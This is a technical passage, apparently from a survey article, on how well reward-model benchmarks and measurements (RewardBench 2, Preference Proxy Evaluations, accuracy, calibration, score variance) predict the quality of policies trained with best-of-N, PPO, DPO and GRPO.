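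| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 24% of pairs divided | Requires the individual ratings | 68% | No simple agreement rate |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 74% for a single designer | Unknown | 61% | Images; one designer's performance is not a ceiling |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | 74% with the same person's earlier choice | 74–85% | 73% | Strong preferences only; 46 repeats |

InstructGPT's reward model had an accuracy of 72%, and its annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. The model was 12 points below the ceiling if most pairs were about equally hard, but it could have been close to the ceiling if difficulty varied enough between pairs. Four votes on each of a couple of thousand pairs would have been enough to tell these cases apart.

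## What benchmark scores measure and how well they predict use

Held-out accuracy is hard to compare across datasets because each dataset has its own accuracy ceiling. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every reward model the same questions, with answers that the benchmark's makers have checked. Developers often choose reward models by their benchmark scores. These scores can't show whether preference data fit the Bradley–Terry model. They also predict the results of best-of-N sampling much better than those of reinforcement learning.

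### What a benchmark can detect

A typical question has a prompt, one correct response and one or more incorrect ones. The reward model scores each response separately and gets the question right if the correct response scores highest. Its benchmark score is the percentage of questions it gets right.

Questions with one correct response and three incorrect ones can't test Bradley–Terry, because comparisons between the correct response and each incorrect one don't form a loop. Nobody records how people would choose among the incorrect responses, so the benchmark can't reveal a cycle among them. It also has no preference probabilities to compare with the model's predictions. A reward model gets the same credit whether it gives the correct response a 51% or a 99% chance of beating the highest-scoring incorrect one.

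A benchmark is only an indirect check on training data, because the score also depends on the language model from which the reward model was built. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork, using two language models. The Skywork data scored higher with both language models. However, the Tulu data scored 69.4% with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the Skywork data scored 66.7% with Tulu 3 8B SFT, so these two scores alone could make the Tulu data look better.

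Unlike checks on preference labels, benchmark questions with fact-checked answers can reveal when a reward model has learned to reward the wrong thing, such as confident false answers.

### RewardBench

The research institute Ai2 launched *RewardBench* in March 2024, and it became the most widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one correct and one incorrect response, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. According to the accompanying paper of the same name, some of the incorrect responses have subtle but verifiable faults, such as a bug in a program or a false statement.

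RewardBench is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, reward models with 8 billion parameters were getting about 90% of its questions right, which left little room to tell good models apart. Many of its prompts also came from public tests of language models, so developers may have trained on them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and its successor agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they trained themselves, which they take as a sign that some developers may have tuned their models to RewardBench.

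### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unpublished prompts from real users. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The last column of the table gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average in the paper, at 84.1%.

| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the incorrect responses | How the researchers checked the answers | Top model |
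|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | False statements | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaking a rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program, then by hand | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong answers | Majority vote among generated answers, then by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Complying with a request the model should refuse | GPT-4o with written criteria, then by hand | 96.7% |
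| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | By hand, but not for every prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | By hand | 81.2% |

Scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, partly because of its format. A reward model that ranks the correct response above any one incorrect response 90% of the time will rank it above all three incorrect responses only 73% of the time if its errors are independent. Depending on how the errors overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

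Some researchers split each RewardBench 2 question into three pairs, which raises the scores again. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this and left out the Ties domain, so its highest score, 93.4% for a version of GPT-5, isn't directly comparable with the 84.1% in the original table.

The overall score is a simple average of the six domain scores, so each Ties question counts almost five times as much as each Focus question. Because some domains are small, the average has a standard error of about 1.3 points for a reward model that scores around 70%. The gains of 0.85 and 1.23 points that Huang and colleagues reported for adding a cyclic part are smaller than one standard error. Because two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing their averages.

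### How the Ties domain compares score gaps

The Ties domain comes closest to testing score differences. One of its prompts is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. The domain's score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct answers.

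Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers "red", "green" and "blue" 5.0, 4.6 and 4.1, and its highest-scoring incorrect answer, "brown", gets 3.0. The model meets the first condition because all three correct answers score higher than "brown". It meets the second because the gap between "blue" and "brown" is 1.1, which is larger than the 0.9 gap between "red" and "blue". If "red" scored 6.0 instead, the model would still meet the first condition but fail the second, because the gap between "red" and "blue" would grow to 1.9.

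This still does not test Bradley–Terry or calibration. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would not change the result, but it would raise the predicted probability that people prefer "blue" to "brown" from 75% to almost 100%. The test also assumes that all correct answers are equally good. If most people prefer "red" to "blue", a reward model that learned this preference accurately could score lower because of it.

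### Predicting best-of-N and PPO results

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is. They generated 16 responses with Tulu 3 8B SFT to each prompt from seven tests, covering mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the average quality of the selected responses was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none.

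This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts best-of-N results, at least for a fairly weak policy. The researchers chose a weak policy because stronger language models answered so many of the prompts correctly that the reward model's choice of response mattered less. The close match is unsurprising, since picking the best of 16 responses is much like picking the best of four.

The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO and averaged its results on nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before training.

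| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and prompts match the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

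Among the nine reward models that matched the policy, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points with no clear effect on the trained policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5%. The reward models built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results but produced some of the worst policies. The highest-scoring one raised the policy's result from 54.1 to just 54.5. A reward model trained on flipped labels, which scored 22.1% on the benchmark, raised it to 54.2.

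Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT are both versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different later training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy. Weakening the drift penalty did not remove the gap. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, but did not test whether this causes the poor results. Because they tested only three mismatched reward models and one policy, their results are a good reason to test a mismatched reward model before using it, but not to rule one out.

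The correlations also depend heavily on the three reward models with flipped labels:

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The 14 without flipped labels | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| The nine that match the policy | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The benchmark clearly separates reward models that learned reversed preferences from the others, but its scores don't usefully predict PPO results among those others. PPO results may level off partly because the researchers reported, for each reward model, only the best policy from several points in training and several settings, which hides any later decline.

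### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested which benchmark measurements predict people's opinions of the trained policy. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. The other contains 2,555 prompts with verifiable answers and 32 responses to each, all from the same language model.

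The first part uses real preferences, but like other Chatbot Arena data it has one vote per pair and no loops of comparisons, so it can't test Bradley–Terry either. Its accuracy ceiling is also unknown, so its scores aren't comparable with RewardBench 2 scores.

The researchers chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each one scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and another of the 16 became the rejected one. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the chosen responses without generating new ones during training. Chatbot Arena users compared the nine resulting policies with one another and with three models that had not had this training, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

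The differences were small. The best policy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for Llama before training, so it would win about 55% of comparisons with the original. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, but within sampling error.

Accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the questions with verifiable answers was less predictive, and mathematics was the most useful subject. RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the results. The researchers had chosen only models that did well on RewardBench, so the remaining differences in score may be mostly noise, and the correlation doesn't show that a higher score is generally a bad sign.

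The researchers also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models whose responses appear in the votes, but how closely this ranking matched the users' ranking had almost no predictive value. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the study by Frick, Li and colleagues, gives separate results for hard prompts. On these, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched the users' ranking almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but agreed with only 57% of individual votes. The policy trained with it scored 1173, below the original Llama.

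A reward model can rank language models well even if it often misjudges individual responses, because many of its errors cancel out when averaged over hundreds of comparisons. In training, however, it chooses between responses from a single language model, and each error puts a wrong label in the training data.

### Worst-case scores

Frick and colleagues also measured accuracy on each of six categories of prompt, including coding, mathematics and hard prompts. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the Arena scores better than its average accuracy did. The highest correlation, 0.80, came from a figure close to each reward model's accuracy in its worst category.

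For example, suppose one reward model is 65% accurate on each of the six kinds of prompt, while another is 69% accurate on five and 45% accurate on coding. Both average 65%, but the second picks the worse coding response more often than the better one, so training on its choices could make the policy worse at coding.

Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak domain during training. This is a danger with PPO, but it fits their experiment less well, because they used DPO on a fixed set of responses. Wrong labels in the weak domain are a simpler explanation. In any case, nine policies are far too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.80 from one of 0.77.

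### Style, rewording and culture

Several benchmarks change the questions in RewardBench to test for particular weaknesses. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench varies the style and length of the responses, and ReWordBench adds typos and paraphrases. A reward model should still prefer the correct response after these changes. If it doesn't, the likely cause is the network or its training data.

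RM-Bench predicted the PPO results no better than RewardBench 2 did. It also gave higher scores to the reward models that produced worse policies. The three built from Llama, which produced the worse policies, scored 70.1% to 71.2%, while the nine that matched the policy scored 65.9% to 69.1%.

A benchmark that covers the policy's intended use may predict the policy's performance better than a general one. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of questions about ten cultures. They also used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Scores on their benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results on cultural tests, while scores on a translated version of RewardBench explained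 less than 10%.

This is the best evidence here for matching the benchmark to the task. The 17 reward models came from various base models, and the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same policy Malik and colleagues used. A mismatch between the reward model and the policy therefore doesn't always prevent a benchmark from predicting the results. However, GPT-4o helped write the benchmark and graded two of the three cultural tests, which may have strengthened the correlation.

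### Newer comparisons with trained policies

Lai and colleagues describe two judges with similar benchmark scores but very different effects. Both are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response, so neither is a Bradley–Terry reward model.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
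| Accuracy on Preference Proxy Evaluations votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices on HelpSteer3 with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Policy trained with this judge | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether each judge's reasons matched a reference explanation. For example, a judge might correctly choose the more sympathetic response, but do so because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could learn to use more bullet points instead of being more sympathetic.

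Across seven judges, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated only weakly (0.37) with the quality of the trained policies, while the share of choices that were correct for sound reasons correlated strongly (0.95). This contrast depends largely on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations are 0.81 and 0.90. Checking the reasons would have helped identify the one serious failure, but the study doesn't show that accuracy is usually a poor predictor. Developers can't run this check on an ordinary reward model, because it outputs only a number.

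An accurate judge can also give rewards that are of little use in training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an accurate judge with 8 billion parameters gave almost the same high reward to every response in the groups the researchers examined. GRPO uses differences in reward within a group, so these rewards gave the policy very little to learn from. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied rewards and produced the best policy. This explanation is tentative because the researchers examined only eight groups of four responses per judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that the version of a judge that is most accurate on a fixed test need not be the best one for training.

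*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test with difficult prompts. Its smallest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, tended to make the policy's responses longer, while one with 72 billion parameters kept their length stable and gave the best results.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify the response that suits a particular user. The paper describes the correlation between benchmark scores and policy quality as strong, but across six reward models the rank correlation was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. A random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

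### How much a few reward models can establish

Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are reliable because they measured each reward model's accuracy on about 1,000 pairs per domain. That sample size makes each accuracy precise, but the correlation is still calculated from six reward models. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the main correlations.

| Benchmark | Use of the reward model | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
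|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, accuracy on votes | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| HelpSteer3, accuracy (Lai and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

These intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the reward models were independent. Malik and colleagues trained many of the 113 models from the same few language models and datasets, so together they provide less information than 113 unrelated models would.

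Testing many measurements on a few policies can also produce strong correlations by chance. Frick and colleagues' two main charts show at least 74 correlations, all based on the same nine policies. With so few policies, a correlation has to be above 0.67 or below −0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. If none of the measurements had any predictive value, about four of the 74 would pass by chance. Accuracy was an obvious measurement to try, so its result is more credible than that of an unusual measurement picked from the chart. The advantage of particular subjects or quantiles needs to be confirmed with new reward models.

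Comparing two judges is enough to show that nearly equal benchmark scores don't guarantee similar policies, but a sample of nine or 17 reward models is too small to show how often the policies differ.

### Reading a benchmark score

Developers should compare reward models by domain before looking at the average. In the RewardBench 2 paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5% and the top Skywork model averages 84.1%, but on mathematics Gemini scores 89.8% and the Skywork model 77.6%. Gemini would therefore be the more promising choice for picking the best of several mathematical answers. If the policy will handle many kinds of prompt, developers should pay particular attention to the reward model's weakest relevant domain.

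The test should also resemble the intended use. For best-of-N sampling, a general benchmark is a reasonable way to narrow down the candidates. For reinforcement learning, developers should also test the reward model on the policy's own responses to prompts from the planned training set. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a language model from the same lineage as the policy, rather than using the finished reward model.

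A low score is more informative than a high one. In the PPO experiment, the three reward models that scored below 42% produced worse policies than all nine matching models that scored higher. That evidence is limited, because all three were trained on deliberately flipped labels. Still, a low score in a relevant domain is a good reason to check for reversed labels, poor data or a weak network before spending money on reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored above 42% produced policies ranging from almost no improvement to the best in the experiment. To choose among these higher-scoring models, developers need to train policies with them, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) did with reward models that covered a range of RewardBench 2 scores.

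## Which measurements predict the trained policy

Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling well and those of reinforcement learning poorly. The reason is hard to identify because these studies compare reward models that differ in many ways at once. Other researchers have run more controlled experiments, in which they treat a second reward model's scores, rather than human judgments, as the true quality of each response. Accuracy again predicts the results of best-of-N better than those of reinforcement learning, while calibration has predicted little so far. The spread of the reward model's scores on the policy's own responses affects how fast the policy learns.

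### Measuring what a policy loses

Collecting human judgments of every intermediate policy would cost far too much, so researchers use a reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of people. They train an ordinary reward model to imitate it, train a policy on this second model, and then score the policy with the gold reward model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measure a policy's failure by comparing its gain with the gain it would have made by training on the gold reward model itself, with the same settings:

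share of gain kept = (quality after training on the reward model − quality before) / (quality after training on the gold reward model − quality before)

Suppose a policy starts with a gold score of 1. Training it on the gold reward model would raise the score to 3, while training it on the ordinary reward model would raise it to 2. The ordinary model's share of the possible gain is then one half. A negative share means that training on the ordinary model lowered the gold score. A stricter definition would compare the trained policy with the best one possible at the same distance from the starting point, but nobody can find that policy for a language model.

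### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this kind of experiment for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimized policies against them. As optimization continued, the reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score, which stood in for true quality, rose, peaked and fell. This is called overoptimization, a term that also covers cases where true quality stalls.

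They found formulas for the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

gold gain = d(α − βd) for best-of-N

gold gain = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

For best-of-N, d² is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d is 1.35 for N = 16 and 2.43 for N = 1,000. The constants α and β depend on the reward model; a larger β means its errors reduce true quality more as the policy drifts. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-16 raises true quality by 0.99 points. The gain peaks at 1.25 when N is about 1,400 and falls to 1.16 when N is 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

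Larger reward models and more data led to better gold scores. A drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or through more data. If so, held-out loss would predict how well a reward model withstands optimization without the need to train a policy. However, the labels came from a gold reward model and always favored the response it scored higher, so they had none of the disagreement found in human votes. The policies and reward models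 were also versions of GPT-3, which is long out of date.

### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each reward model as gold and the other nine as imitations, which gave 90 combinations. The reward models and the policy all started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. For best-of-N, the policy wrote 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 RewardBench prompts. The researchers ran PPO without a drift penalty.

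A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench responses correlated with the share of gain its policy kept, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The Pearson correlations were 0.75 and 0.64, so accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation in best-of-N results and 41% of the variation in PPO results. Policies whose reward models were almost equally accurate could keep very different shares of the gain.

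These correlations are probably higher than a developer would find when choosing between real candidates. The ten reward models differed mainly in how many labels were flipped, which affects accuracy directly. When Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data, accuracy predicted best-of-N results less well than when they varied the size of the network. They suggest this was because the models trained on different amounts of data had similar accuracies. The 90 combinations also come from only ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent combinations would.

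The PPO rank correlation of 0.61 is also uncertain because a separate comparison of drift penalties, with the same reward models, gave 0.48 without a penalty. Penalties of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 gave 0.50, 0.67 and 0.63. A moderate penalty may make PPO more predictable, but part of the improvement could be chance, since the two results without a penalty differ by 0.13.

### Which responses to measure accuracy on

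The best test pairs depend on how the developer will use the reward model. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was most predictive for best-of-N when the test paired a middling response with a poor one, and for PPO when it paired a very good response with a middling one. PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model increasingly has to compare good responses with one another.

For best-of-N, a reward model's accuracy predicted the policy's results better when both were measured on the same type of prompt. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with the policy's results on mathematics, while accuracy on other categories reached at most 0.34. With PPO, accuracy on mathematics was the worst predictor of results on mathematics, with a correlation of 0.15. The researchers suggest that training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's behaviour on others, which doesn't happen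 in best-of-N.

Accuracy predicted the policy's results slightly better when it was measured with more responses per prompt. With two responses, the correlation between accuracy and the policy's results was 0.64 for both best-of-N and PPO. With five responses, which form ten pairs, it was 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.67 for PPO. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the researchers held the number of comparisons fixed and simulated annotators who followed Bradley–Terry, extra responses still helped to predict best-of-N results but made little difference for PPO.

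### Why calibration error predicted almost nothing

In the test with five responses, the expected calibration error (ECE) had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with best-of-N results and 0.06 with PPO results. These low correlations don't show that calibration is useless, because dividing the scores by a temperature changes ECE but not best-of-N results, and the PPO policies were trained without a drift penalty, which is one of the main reasons the size of the scores matters.

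The researchers also compared the predicted probabilities with the gold reward model's rankings, in which the better response always wins, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well those probabilities are calibrated to annotators' votes.

### Why equal accuracy can hide different failures

Accuracy would determine how much true quality a policy gains if the reward model's errors were simple noise. Suppose each score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow Gaussian distributions. Let s be the share of the variance in the reward model's scores that comes from the gold score. Then

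accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

and each extra point of reward brings s points of true quality on average. An accuracy of 75% means that s is 0.5, so half of any gain in reward is real. At 65% accuracy only 21% of the gain is real, and at 90% it is 90%.

Under these assumptions, true quality never falls as the reward rises. Yet Gao and colleagues observed such falls, and so did Wen and colleagues for some gold reward models. True quality hardly declined when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels. When 15% of the labels were flipped, it declined for nearly every imitation of the gold model, including some that were about as accurate as the imitations of the unflipped model.

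Rare but large errors can cause this. Suppose one response in 100 contains a fault, such as flattering the user, that the reward model scores above any response without it. Only 2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the fault can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points. But a faulty response will appear among 16 samples 15% of the time and among 100 samples 63% of the time, and selecting the highest-scoring sample will then select a faulty one. Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because the policy can learn to produce the fault every time.

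### Score variance and the speed of learning

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with the variance of its scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. In the simplest mathematical model of a policy, each response has its own adjustable weight, and training changes that weight in proportion to

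probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C equally often. If their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the pushes on their weights are +0.33, 0 and −0.33. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 keep the same order but make the pushes 100 times weaker, so the policy barely changes.

Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would fix this example, but not every reward model. A reward model might separate fluent responses from gibberish by ten points while giving nearly the same score to everything the policy writes. The policy would then have little to learn from, even though the scores vary widely overall. Razin and colleagues therefore put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances.

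The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the policy's average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, so they also tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

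The gold reward model in this experiment was ArmoRM. The researchers trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of prompts for which the training pairs came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order.

| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
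|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the compressed reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, it improved faster with one of the imitations than with ArmoRM. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94.

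The correlation of 0.83 comes from six reward models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five ordinary models in the same order, and differ only in where they place the artificial sixth. The experiment shows that an accurate reward model can train a policy poorly if its variance is low, but a developer choosing among the five ordinary models could have used either measurement.

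Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses was a bad guide to the trained policy, since it ranked the five reward models in nearly the opposite order. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing accuracy on responses from the policy's starting model. The results probably differ because of the training data. Wen and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same pairs, so a model with more flipped labels was likely to be worse on every kind of response. Razin and colleagues changed where the training responses came from, which raised accuracy on some responses but lowered it on others.

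High variance helps only if the rewards generally favor better responses. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the least accurate model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward but not in true quality. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy. In longer training, policies trained on imitations stopped improving sooner than those trained on ArmoRM, and some may get worse. Variance is therefore more useful for predicting how quickly a policy learns, and accuracy for predicting what it ends up learning.

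None of this matters for best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Measuring reward variance requires no labels. A developer can sample ten responses from the policy to each of a few hundred training prompts, score them with the reward model, compute the variance of the scores for each prompt, and average across prompts. To compare reward models, the developer should first rescale each model's scores to have the same spread on a fixed set of varied responses.

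### Errors that help or do no harm

Standard accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors hardly affect training and others can speed it up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* derives this from the same rule for how a policy's weights change.

Suppose the best response has a true quality of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. The policy initially gives the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so its average quality is −0.62. If the rewards are correct, the push on each response is its probability times the difference between its quality and this average. That is 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.28, for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, for the best one, so the policy moves towards the mediocre response. Once it gives that response almost every time, the average is close to 0.8 and the best response is both rare and only slightly better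 than average, so training can stall for a very long time.

If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98, the push on the mediocre response becomes slightly negative, and the push on the best response is 0.02. The error therefore keeps the policy from getting stuck on the mediocre response. The paper also classes a wrong reward as harmless in most cases if it is still below the policy's average or if the policy almost never gives the response.

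The researchers found a similar problem when training a language model to follow two instructions at once. If the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it to follow both.

This analysis leads to a harm-aware version of accuracy, which counts a wrong ranking as an error only if some rejected response scores at least as high as the policy's average reward for that prompt. Suppose the average is 0.5, the chosen response scores −1 and the rejected one scores −0.4. The ranking is wrong but doesn't count as an error, because training would not push the policy toward either response. If the rejected response scores 0.9 instead, the ranking counts as an error. However, the measure can be too lenient. If the chosen response is the best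 one possible, a score of −1 pushes the policy away from the response it should learn.

The researchers trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, using ArmoRM as the gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policy's gain better than standard accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to generate did not consistently improve the predictions.

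Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts. This fits the earlier PPO results with RewardBench 2 and is a good reason to test reward models on the prompts they will score. The correlations are also well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. The 13 reward models were chosen for variety, not made by flipping labels in one dataset, so they probably differed in many ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

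### Calibration during training

A reward model calibrated on a fixed dataset may become miscalibrated as the policy changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured this on 25,600 answers that a policy wrote during training. Their judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an added layer that outputs the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and then left it unchanged. They compared it with a judge that was built from the same language model and calibrated the same way, but that takes the probability from the model's next-word prediction.

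The researchers used GRPO to train the same policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with each judge. They also trained it with the answer key and with random rewards.

| Reward used in training | ECE on the policy's answers | Policy's accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Next-word judge | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Judge with the added layer | 0.074 | 76.8% |
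| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

The better-calibrated judge stayed calibrated throughout training, with its average reward 4 to 6 percentage points away from the policy's true accuracy. But the 1.3-point difference between the two judges' policies is within the noise (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1 points). Even a clear difference would not have shown that calibration was the cause, because the better-calibrated judge also ranked answers more accurately. When only one of eight answers was correct, it gave that answer the highest score 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the other judge.

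GRPO also cancels some calibration errors. It uses only differences in reward within a group, so scoring all eight answers 0.1 too low doesn't change the policy update. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, so there was no useful distinction for either judge's scores to capture.

The judge was less well calibrated on hard problems. On a set of problems that the starting policy mostly failed, Agnihotri and Kapoor found that the judge's average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The reward also included partial credit for correct steps. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and incorrect ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. The resulting policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained with the answer key, but this difference is also within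 the noise.

The experiment used one run per reward and a judge from the researchers' own company. It tested whether answers were correct, not whether people preferred them. It shows that a judge can stay fairly well calibrated while a policy changes, but not that better calibration produces a better policy.

### Accurate judges with nearly constant rewards

The judges in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* are a more realistic example of low variance than a reward model with artificially compressed scores. Each judge estimates the probability that a response meets each criterion on a checklist, and the reward is the weighted average of these probabilities. The table compares four sizes of judge. Agreement is the judge's macro-F1 score against GPT-4o's decisions on science questions, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o also graded the trained policies from 0 to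 1.

| Size of judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

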